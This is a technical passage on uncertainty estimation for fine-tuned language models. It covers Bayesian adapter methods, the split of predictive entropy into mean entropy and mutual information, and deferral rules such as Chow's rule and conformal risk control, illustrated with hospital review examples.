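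The *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* tests used ten samples and models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All the sampling methods were about equally slow and much slower than plain LoRA, but they needed no more memory because the samples ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA's memory use during prediction grew steeply with model size. The table's figure of 1.004 is consistent with this, since Lin and colleagues discuss it as memory for training.

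A developer can avoid the extra prediction time by merging the mean adapter into the frozen weights. Bayesian-LoRA allows this, and so does *BaLoRA* (2026), in which the amount of noise on the adapter depends on the input. The merged model is a point estimate, so it has no disagreement between samples to measure, though it may still be better calibrated than a model from ordinary training.

A hospital could use the merged model for most cases and draw samples only when its answer looks doubtful. This would save most of the computation, but it would miss cases where the merged model is confident but the samples would have disagreed.

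### Unfamiliar questions

To test the methods under distribution shift, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA and then asked it questions from other sources. For ARC-C, which is fairly similar, the calibration error was 22.2 with plain LoRA, 9.4 with temperature scaling, 8.1 with Bayesian-LoRA and 5.5 with Laplace-LoRA. For professional and academic subjects, which are much further away, the results were:

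| Method | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 30.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| BLoB | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA did best in three of the four subjects, but its calibration was still much worse than on OpenBookQA, where its calibration error was 5.7. It answered about half of the health questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 13 points on average. If a hospital chose its review threshold using familiar questions, more errors than expected would therefore go unreviewed.

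The last-layer version of Laplace-LoRA was well calibrated on OpenBookQA, with an error of 5.4, but it was almost as bad as plain LoRA on the distant subjects. This might be expected because it keeps the earlier layers fixed. Dialameh and colleagues found something similar when they removed the Bayesian treatment from one quarter of a model's layers at a time. On OpenBookQA, removing it from the last quarter raised the calibration error from 5.8 to 6.6, while removing it from the first quarter raised the error to 13.5.

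### How large the models get

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, with 14 billion and 30 billion weights, on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. For the smaller model, the calibration error was 12.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7 with temperature scaling, 7.1 with Laplace-LoRA and 5.8 with Bayesian-LoRA. For the larger model, the errors were 9.0, 8.9, 7.1 and 6.3, in the same order. Bayesian-LoRA raised accuracy from 49.8% to 51.1% on the smaller model and left it almost unchanged on the larger one.

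These errors concern the model's predictions of the next token in its written reasoning, not its confidence in the final answer. Next-token predictions can be well calibrated and still not indicate that the final answer is wrong.

The largest language model with a Bayesian adapter appears to be the 32-billion-weight model on which Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues tested ScalaBL in 2025. The 30-billion-weight model from 2026 is slightly smaller and uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. The largest current models have trillions of weights, and evidence is missing at that scale. The size of the adapter doesn't rule them out, since ScalaBL adds the same 16 numbers to a layer of any width, but sampling takes more compute as each pass through the frozen model does.

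### Distributions inside mixture models

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many parallel subnetworks called experts (unrelated to human experts). A small network called the router scores the subnetworks for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so the model can have a great many weights but use only a fraction of them at a time. Bayesian methods can also place a distribution on the router or the subnetworks.

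*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) applies Bayesian inference to the router. A small added network reads each token and outputs a Gaussian over the router's scores, including the correlations between subnetworks' scores. The method draws 35 sets of scores, converts each to probabilities, averages them, and sends the token to the subnetworks with the highest averages. Only the scores are random, so the large subnetworks run once, and the method adds about 1% to the computation.

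On OpenBookQA, calibration error fell from 25.2 to 1.5 in a model with 3 billion weights and from 16.8 to 5.4 in one with 16 billion, with almost no change in accuracy. Dropout on the router reduced it to 3.7 and 10.3. These are large gains for so little computation, but the method keeps all the weights fixed, so its distribution describes uncertainty about where to send a token and does not approximate a posterior over weights. Li and Wicker tested it only on multiple-choice questions and left models above 70 billion weights to future work.

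Dialameh and colleagues instead fitted a Laplace approximation to the second layer of every subnetwork. These weights are part of the original model, so the method does not depend on an adapter. In the same 16-billion-weight model, calibration error on WinoGrande-S fell from 32.6 to 2.5, compared with 4.3 for Laplace-LoRA. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they reported an error of 11.5, against 10.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, although they describe their method as the best calibrated on every benchmark for this model.

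Their test under distribution shift is also hard to interpret. They fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on other datasets, but nearly every method's calibration stayed within a point or two of its result after training on those datasets directly. In a similar test by Lin and colleagues, calibration got much worse.

### What the frozen weights hide

Freezing $W_0$ treats billions of weights as known exactly. Sommer and Rügamer defend this as a practical compromise, since few teams have the resources to fine-tune all the weights of such a model even with standard methods. But the average then accounts only for what remains uncertain given the fine-tuning examples, not for what the model failed to learn in pre-training.

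Suppose the model's raw score for "this drug is safe" is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If uncertainty about the adapter gives the score a variance of 0.25, the averaged probability is still 0.95. Now suppose the pre-training text barely mentioned the drug, and a distribution over the frozen weights would add a variance of 4, lowering the averaged probability to 0.86. An adapter-level method leaves out this second variance and still reports 0.95, so a pharmacist who reviews only answers below 0.9 would not see this one.

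More samples do not help, because they all share the same $W_0$. An ensemble of separately fine-tuned adapters has the same limitation. Random changes to the adapter can still make predictions vary on unfamiliar inputs, as the better results under distribution shift suggest. However, the amount of variation depends on how the adapter acts on the input, and it need not reflect how well the pre-training text covered the subject.

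*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes visible uncertainty, which is disagreement between plausible models, from invisible uncertainty, which is error they all share, for example because none can represent the truth. The disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, but the shared error can remain, so a posterior can become very narrow around a wrong answer. Freezing most of the weights restricts the available models further, so it may hide some of the disagreement that full retraining would reveal.

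### Calibration gains do not reorder the cases

Most of the evidence for these methods is measurements of accuracy, calibration error and average loss. Lin and colleagues argue that better calibration improves decisions about when to trust a model, because a well-calibrated model is more likely to skip questions it would probably get wrong. This is reasonable if the hospital reviews every answer below a fixed confidence level, but an expert who has time for only a fixed number of cases needs a better ranking of which answers are likely to be wrong.

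On WinoGrande-S, where every question has two possible answers, temperature scaling can reduce calibration error from about 30 to 13 without changing which cases the expert reviews. Averaging over adapters can change how cases are ranked by predictive entropy, but a lower calibration error does not show that the ranking changed or improved.

Several experiments come closer to answering the question but don't settle it. Li and Wicker measured how well a router's uncertainty separates OpenBookQA from other datasets, not right answers from wrong ones. The variance of the router's scores had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.65 for the entropy of an ordinary router. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues added heavy noise to radiology images and asked a model questions about them. Predictive entropy on the wrongly answered questions was much higher with BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and training-free Bayesianization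 than with plain LoRA, and temperature scaling was again competitive. But the comparison covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether right answers had lower entropy, as they must for entropy to be useful in choosing what to review.

Each model also chose which training examples a person should label, ten at a time, starting from ten random ones. The task was to match a plotted curve to its formula. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended with a lower average loss than the point estimates, so their uncertainty scores probably carried useful information about individual cases. But the Bayesian models chose examples by the disagreement between samples, while the others used predictive entropy, so the test does not separate the effect of the averaging from that of the score. An example can also teach the model a lot even if the model would have got it right.

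## Computing predictive entropy and splitting it into parts

Predictive entropy and disagreement between weight samples can both be computed from the same $S$ forward passes, whichever method supplies the samples. Disagreement accounts for part of the entropy, and the rest is uncertainty within each sample's own prediction.

### From forward passes to a score

With $\bar p_k$ for the averaged probability of answer $k$ out of $K$, predictive entropy is

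$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

An answer with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ answers are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693 for two answers and 2.303 for ten.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, used this score with Monte Carlo dropout to decide which medical exam questions a model should leave to a clinician. Their procedure has five steps:

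1. Run the question through the network $S$ times with different dropout masks, and turn each set of raw scores into probabilities. They used 15 passes.
2. Average the $S$ sets of probabilities.
3. Optionally, adjust the average with a temperature fitted on separate data.
4. Compute the entropy and divide it by $\log K$, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
5. Subtract that number from 1 to get a confidence score, and refer the question to a clinician if the score is below a threshold.

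If the averaged probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.80. Dividing by $\log 3$ gives 0.73, so the confidence score is 0.27.

Dividing by $\log K$ doesn't change the order of cases within one task, but it can make comparisons between tasks misleading. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two diagnoses. Its estimated chance of being wrong is one half however many options there are, but the divided score is 1 if there are two options and 0.30 if there are ten. A hospital that applied one threshold to both tasks could review the two-option case and accept the ten-option case.

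### The split

Let $p^{(s)}$ be the prediction from weight sample $s$. Its KL divergence from the average $\bar p$ measures how far that sample departs from the consensus. Averaged over the samples, this is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(s)}\,\|\,\bar p\bigr) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\sum_k p^{(s)}_k \log p^{(s)}_k \;-\; \sum_k \Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p^{(s)}_k\Bigr) \log \bar p_k$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the separate predictions, with a minus sign. The bracket in the second term is just $\bar p_k$, so that term equals $H(\bar p)$. Rearranging gives

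$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr)}_{\text{mean entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(s)}\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Researchers commonly use mean entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are right. Mutual information is also the expected amount of information that the true label would give about which weight sample is right. It is never negative, so the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the mean entropy.

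### Three X-rays

Suppose four weight samples each give a probability of pneumonia for three X-rays:

| X-ray | Probabilities from the four samples | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Agreed | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

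A rule based on predictive entropy treats the ambiguous and disputed X-rays alike, because the predicted probability averages 0.5 for both. But the ambiguous image may be blurred or show a shadow that fits either diagnosis, in which case another scan may help more than another reading. The disputed image may be easy for a radiologist to read but unlike the training images.

If the hospital had used a point estimate, training only one of the four networks, it would have accepted that network's answer on the disputed X-ray, because each network's entropy there is only 0.056. The agreed X-ray also has an entropy of 0.056, whether or not the patient has pneumonia, because the formula does not use the true label.

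The number of samples also affects the entropy estimate. Suppose half of the posterior gives the disputed X-ray a probability of 0.99 and the other half gives it 0.01. Four independent draws all come from the same half one time in eight, and the entropy then falls to 0.056. With 15 draws, this happens about one time in 16,000. Hossain and colleagues found that their calibration and error measures were stable with ten or more passes.

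### Errors that entropy misses

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the split in a way that shows what it leaves out. They draw an answer from the model's own prediction and penalise it by the negative logarithm of its true probability. With $p^{\text{true}}$ for the true probabilities, the expected penalty is

$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \log p^{\text{true}}_k = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar p\,\|\,p^{\text{true}}\bigr)}_{\text{bias}} + \text{mutual information} + \text{mean entropy}$$

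The last two terms add up to predictive entropy. The bias is the distance between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities. If only 20% of patients with X-rays like the agreed one have pneumonia, the bias is 1.54, far larger than the entropy of 0.056. But nobody can compute the bias for a new patient, because the true probabilities are unknown.

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) doubted that entropy is suited to detecting errors because of the same weakness. A sharply peaked prediction has low entropy whether it is right or wrong. They proposed training a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true answer. The classifier must be right if that probability is above one half and wrong if it is below $1/K$. But the second network needs examples of mistakes to learn from, and a classifier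 that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few mistakes on that data.

If a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights matches the truth, the split can attribute uncertainty to the wrong source. Suppose a disease is present only in patients with exactly one of two findings, and all four combinations of findings are equally common. A logistic regression on the two findings cannot represent this rule. With enough data, it gives every patient a probability of 0.5, with a mean entropy of 0.693 and no mutual information. The split therefore attributes all the uncertainty to the data, although a network with one hidden layer could learn the rule exactly. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that, in general, bias that a method ignores inflates the aleatoric estimate and shrinks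 the epistemic one.

An approximation that is too narrow also underestimates uncertainty. For example, a variational Gaussian may cover only the half of the posterior that gives the disputed X-ray a probability of 0.99. Every sample drawn from it then agrees, and the predictive entropy is low. The hospital can discover such confident errors only if radiologists also read some of the low-entropy X-rays.

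### How temperature and label smoothing change the score

Dividing a network's raw scores by a temperature changes the entropy without changing the network's answer. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give an entropy of 0.37. A temperature of 2 raises it to 0.58, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.09. A team that recalibrates its model therefore has to choose its review threshold again.

With more than two possible answers, applying a temperature to the averaged prediction can change how cases rank by entropy as well as by confidence. A case with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on two answers has an entropy of 0.67. A case with 0.55 on its top answer and 0.045 on each of ten others has an entropy of 1.72. At a temperature of 0.5, the first case's entropy becomes 0.62 and the second's becomes 0.38, so the expert would now see the two-answer case first.

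The order of temperature scaling and averaging also matters. Hossain and colleagues apply the temperature to the average, which has no effect on the disputed X-ray because its average is 0.5. Applying a temperature of 2 to each sample before averaging moves the four probabilities to about 0.91 and 0.09. Predictive entropy stays at 0.693, but mutual information falls from 0.637 to 0.39, so much of the uncertainty previously attributed to disagreement is now attributed to ambiguity.

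Label smoothing changes the score by changing the training targets. The target for the correct answer goes from 1 to $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$, and the target for each other answer goes from 0 to $\alpha/K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and two answers, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. A network that matches them has an entropy of 0.20 even on the clearest image. With ten answers, the entropy is 0.50. If the hospital kept an old threshold of 0.1, the radiologist would receive nearly every X-ray. Mean entropy also rises, which makes the images look more ambiguous than they are.

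### Does mutual information measure lack of knowledge?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) treats epistemic uncertainty as the part that can be reduced and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that cannot. It gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from too little data to be sure. More data would make the forecaster surer of the 20% estimate, but would not make rain easier to predict in the 50% case.

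Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the distinction but argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of ignorance. Suppose nothing is known about a case, so every probability of pneumonia between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Predictive entropy is then 0.693, of which mutual information makes up 0.193. If all probabilities except 0 and 1 are then ruled out, and those two remain equally plausible, more is known about the case, but mutual information rises to its maximum of 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses.

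They also object to using mean entropy as a measure of ambiguity. A model with no information about a case has no basis for estimating how ambiguous it is, yet the formula still returns a definite value, here 0.5. Mean entropy is supposed to be irreducible, but it fell in three of four experiments when they trained networks on increasing amounts of data. Subtracting mutual information from the total therefore does not necessarily give the true ambiguity.

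Another of their experiments shows how much the split depends on the method. They trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation, but the Laplace approximation put almost all of the increase into mutual information, while the ensemble divided it between both parts. A radiologist told why the model was uncertain could therefore get a different explanation from each method.

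One reply to the objection about ignorance is that it assumes a particular definition of epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof and others for the machine learning conference ICLR, notes that a model undecided between 0 and 1 has maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement, but almost none if it means the number of hypotheses not yet ruled out. The post treats both definitions as equally well founded. It also reports that the two parts of the split are strongly correlated in practice, which suggests that the formulas do not isolate two separate things.

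Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, can contradict its usual measure, mutual information. In a medical version of his example, every training image comes from an old scanner, and its label is a fair coin flip. Images from a new scanner all have the same label, but the old images don't indicate which one. The mutual information for an image from the new scanner is 0.693, and no number of old images reduces it. A single labelled image from the new scanner reduces it to zero. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data one can collect. Even if one training image in 10,000 came from the new scanner, a set of 5,000 images would on average leave 61% of the uncertainty.

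Young also shows that an ensemble can miss the epistemic part entirely. If every member learns the exact Bayesian prediction, the members agree and the estimated mutual information is zero, however large the true value is. The split is then wrong, but the predictive entropy is still correct because each member already predicts the Bayesian average.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the confusion to having two words for many quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for noise in the training data, noise in the test data and mean entropy, although these can all differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision at hand and the loss it may cause, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available decision under the model's own probabilities. This gives entropy if the loss is the negative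 log probability of the true answer, variance if it is squared error, and one minus the maximum probability if it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

This approach also shows when entropy ranks cases badly for a particular purpose. Suppose missing a pneumonia has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a patient with a 9% chance of pneumonia, sending the patient home and treating them both have an expected loss of about 0.9. For a patient with a 50% chance, treatment is clearly better and has an expected loss of 0.5. The first patient therefore has the higher expected loss but the lower entropy, 0.30 against 0.69.

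Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, predictive entropy is the model's best estimate of its own expected loss, while mutual information estimates how far entropy would fall with unlimited further data. Both estimates rely on the model's beliefs, so they can be badly wrong. In some earlier experiments, assuming that all the entropy would eventually disappear would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

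Others defend the distinction but concede that it is relative. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss counts as random only until someone measures the coin's exact motion, so the two categories are clear only within a chosen model. *JUCAL* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating both parts, presents the definitions as a guide to intuition and notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Similarly, the mean entropy of the small transformer studied by Qchohi and Rossi fell as its input contained more worked examples. In medicine, a second scan can have the same effect. Sale and others (2026), whom Alamri and colleagues cite, maintain that the distinction is sound and that its problems come from the current mathematics.

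Alamri and colleagues give the most useful reason for treating the labels as relative. If a hospital trains four networks and will use one chosen at random, the disagreement between the networks is uncertainty about which one it will get. If it uses the average of all four instead, the same disagreement becomes part of the entropy of a single prediction, but the expected penalty is the same.

### Which quantity for which purpose

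Predictive entropy is better than mutual information for deciding whether a person should check an answer now. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. The averaged prediction has an even chance of being wrong on both the ambiguous X-ray and the disputed one, if its probabilities are right. A rule based on mutual information would send the disputed X-ray to the radiologist but accept the prediction on the ambiguous one. The split can still help in choosing what the radiologist should do next, but only as a hint, given the evidence on how it varies between methods.

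Mutual information is more useful for choosing new training data. If the disputed X-ray turns out to show pneumonia, the probability that one of the two samples predicting 0.99 is right rises from one half to 0.99. Paying an expert to label the ambiguous X-ray would not help identify the right sample, because all four would remain equally plausible. Bickford Smith and colleagues present experiments in active learning, where the model chooses which examples a person labels. Mutual information led to better predictions than entropy did, even though it was the worse estimate of the long-run fall in entropy. They suggest that it works because it tracks how much the next label will reveal about the weights, and active learning usually plans only a few labels ahead.

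A label can reveal much about the weights without improving the predictions that matter. Young's analysis subtracts the information that would be redundant once the target case's answer was known. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise report better results from choosing examples for their effect on predictions. Under this approach, a hospital about to install a new scanner would label images that will improve predictions on that scanner, even if images from the old one cause more disagreement.

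## Turning an uncertainty score into a rule for expert review

A rule for deciding whether a radiologist should read an X-ray combines the model's probabilities with how much harm an error does, how much a review costs and how often the radiologist is wrong. A predictive entropy of 0.5 is not enough to make that decision without the other information.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of $p_{\max}$. If its probabilities are right, that answer is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}$. Accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p_{\max})\,C_{\text{error}}$, where $C_{\text{error}}$ is the cost of an error. Sending the case to an expert costs $C_{\text{review}}$, and the expert is also wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

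$$(1-p_{\max})\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}} + \varepsilon\, C_{\text{error}}, \quad\text{or}\quad 1-p_{\max} > \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}} + \varepsilon.$$

If an error costs 100, a review costs 8 and the expert is wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of a review is 8 + 5 = 13. The hospital should therefore send the radiologist every case with an error probability above 13%. For an X-ray with an error probability of 20%, accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of 20, so the radiologist should read it. The hospital should accept the answer if the error probability is 10%, because the expected cost is then 10. The threshold would be 8% with a perfect expert and 38% with one who is wrong 30% of the time.

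This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in papers of 1957 and 1970. The original assigns a fixed cost to rejecting a case and doesn't model what happens to the case afterwards. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form in which the review cost can differ between cases. For example, if a CT scan takes longer to read than an X-ray and costs 20 to review, its threshold is 25%.

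The rule needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for problems with two possible answers. With a threshold of 13%, the hospital accepts the top answer whether its probability is 0.90 or 0.99. But if the model reports 0.90 on cases where it is right only 80% of the time, the hospital pays an average of 20 for each of them instead of 13 for a review. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and others, who found that Chow's rule did badly when the probabilities had large errors and who proposed a separate threshold for each class.

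### Entropy against maximum probability

Chow's rule uses the maximum probability, not entropy. With two possible answers, both scores rank every case identically, because entropy falls steadily as the maximum probability rises from 0.5 to 1. Any threshold on one score therefore has an equivalent on the other. For example, an error probability of 13% always corresponds to an entropy of 0.386 nats.

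With three or more answers, they can disagree:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.950 | 0.4 |

If the expert has time for only one of these cases and picks the one with higher entropy, they will review the second, although the model is more likely to be wrong on the first. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other answers, and that spread does not affect the chance that the top answer is wrong.

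The same problem affects a fixed threshold. With ten possible answers, an entropy of 0.5 can mean an error probability of 20%, if all the remaining probability is on one other answer, or 9%, if it is spread evenly over the other nine. If the expert should review outputs with an error probability above 13%, the first case needs review and the second does not, but no entropy threshold can separate them because they have the same entropy.

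When all errors are equally serious and the network's probabilities are correct, maximum probability is a better score than entropy, which approximates it. A real network's probabilities are not exactly correct, so entropy could still rank errors better, but only experiments can show whether it does.

When some errors are worse than others, neither score is enough. The hospital should use the score proposed by Bickford Smith and colleagues, which is the expected loss of the best available decision, and defer when it exceeds the loss from a review. Suppose that missing a pneumonia has a loss of 100, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 10, and a review has a loss of 5, including the radiologist's expected errors. For a patient with probability $p$ of pneumonia, the expected loss is $100p$ for sending the patient home and $10(1-p)$ for treatment. A review is worthwhile only if both exceed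 5, which happens when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.5.

A patient with a 6% chance of pneumonia therefore needs expert review, but not one with a 60% chance, even though the 6% case has lower predictive entropy (0.23 versus 0.67 nats).

### Coverage and selective risk

A review rule can be too cautious or not cautious enough, and two numbers describe the trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define coverage as the share of cases for which the model's answer stands, and selective risk as the error rate among those cases. With $g_i = 1$ if the model keeps case $i$ and 0 if it defers,

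$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i \,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is wrong}]}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

The table shows ten X-rays with two possible diagnoses each, sorted from the lowest entropy to the highest. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the model keeps that case and all those above it.

| Case | Entropy | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
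|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Right | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | Right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | Right | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | Right | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.31 | Right | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.40 | Right | 0.7 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.52 | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.61 | Right | 0.9 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.68 | Wrong | 1.0 | 0.300 |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, the AURC, is the average of the selective risks, here 0.128. A perfect ranking would put the three wrong answers last and give 0.065, while a random ranking would give 0.30 on average. The AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the ranking, so even a perfect ranking gives an AURC above zero if the model makes any errors. The AUROC measures only the ranking. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in 17 of the 21 pairs of a wrong and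 a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.81.

Coverage at a fixed risk is often more useful to a hospital. If the hospital can tolerate an error rate of 15% among unreviewed cases, its highest possible coverage is 0.7, with a selective risk of 0.143. The radiologist then reads three X-rays, including two of the three the model got wrong.

Selective risk does not count the expert's mistakes. If the radiologist is wrong 5% of the time, the expected error rate over all ten patients is (1 + 3 × 0.05)/10 = 11.5%. Two hospitals with the same model and threshold can therefore have equal selective risk but different overall error rates if their radiologists differ in accuracy.

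The AURC also averages over coverages that the hospital would never use, and it does not depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. For example, Hossain and colleagues found that their method for medical exam questions did not improve the AURC but nearly eliminated confident errors on the most serious questions by deferring more of them.

### Setting the threshold

With the costs used earlier, Chow's rule defers every two-answer case with an entropy above 0.386. In the table it keeps cases 1 to 6, which costs 100 for the one error and 13 for each of four reviews, or 152 in total. Keeping only the first four cases would have cost 78. Case 5 was wrong even though its entropy implies an error probability of only about 6%. The model may be overconfident, or this may be bad luck, but ten cases are too few to tell.

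A larger set of held-out cases allows the hospital to choose a threshold from observed errors instead of trusting the model's probabilities:

1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training or recalibrating the model.
2. Compute the uncertainty score for each case and sort the cases by it.
3. Calculate the selective risk, or the total cost, at every possible threshold.
4. Choose the highest coverage that meets the target risk, or the threshold with the lowest total cost.

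The chosen threshold will usually look better on these cases than on new ones, because the search favours thresholds that benefited from chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this with an upper bound on the true selective risk. If the model keeps $n$ held-out cases and gets $k$ of them wrong, the bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true rate exceeds the bound with probability at most $\delta$. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure that the selective risk is below 1% therefore needs about 300 kept cases with no errors.

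Trying several thresholds increases the chance that one of the bounds fails. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries about 13 thresholds on 5,000 cases, and divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. The hospital then needs about 550 error-free cases instead of 300. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and as many to check it. For a target error rate of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the classifier kept 79% of the new images and got 0.92% of those it kept wrong.

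The method's bound holds for any uncertainty score, but with a bad score the model may have to defer many more cases to reach the target, or may not reach it at all.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses a simpler correction and gives a different kind of guarantee. The version in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) requires a bounded loss that can only fall as the rule becomes stricter. One such loss is 1 if the model keeps a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ held-out cases and a target $\alpha$, the hospital chooses the loosest threshold for which

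$$\frac{\text{number of kept errors} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the model's answer for the next patient is wrong. With 999 held-out cases and a target of 2%, the hospital can allow up to 19 unreviewed wrong answers among those cases. The chance that the next patient receives an unreviewed wrong answer is then at most 2%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this chance is an average over possible held-out sets as well as over patients. An unlucky held-out set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound instead limits how often that happens. The 2% is also a share of all patients, so if the model keeps 60% of cases, a 2% error rate corresponds to a selective risk of 3.3%.

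Selective risk itself does not meet the requirement, because it can rise as the rule becomes stricter. In the table, lowering the coverage from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the selective risk from 0.143 to 0.200, because both removed cases were right. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the procedure is stable, meaning that adding or removing one held-out case changes the risk very little on average. If the average change is at most $\beta$, running the procedure with a target of $\alpha - \beta$ keeps the risk below $\alpha$.

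The stability of the chosen threshold depends on how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. If it separates them well, the selective risk usually crosses the target clearly at one point. If it separates them poorly, the selective risk can stay close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, and removing one case can change the chosen threshold by a large amount.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90% on the images the model kept. The estimated $\beta$ was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and just above 90% with it. A method that, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, limits the probability of missing the target was more conservative and kept fewer images. Angelopoulos estimated $\beta$ by resampling the held-out images but leaves a proof that this is reliable to future work, so the practical version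 does not have a strict guarantee.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead bounds how far the risk can exceed the target. With $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ held-out labelled cases, the excess is at most of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many cases, while trying more thresholds raises it only slightly.

### When the data shift

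All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that exchangeability may not hold in practice.

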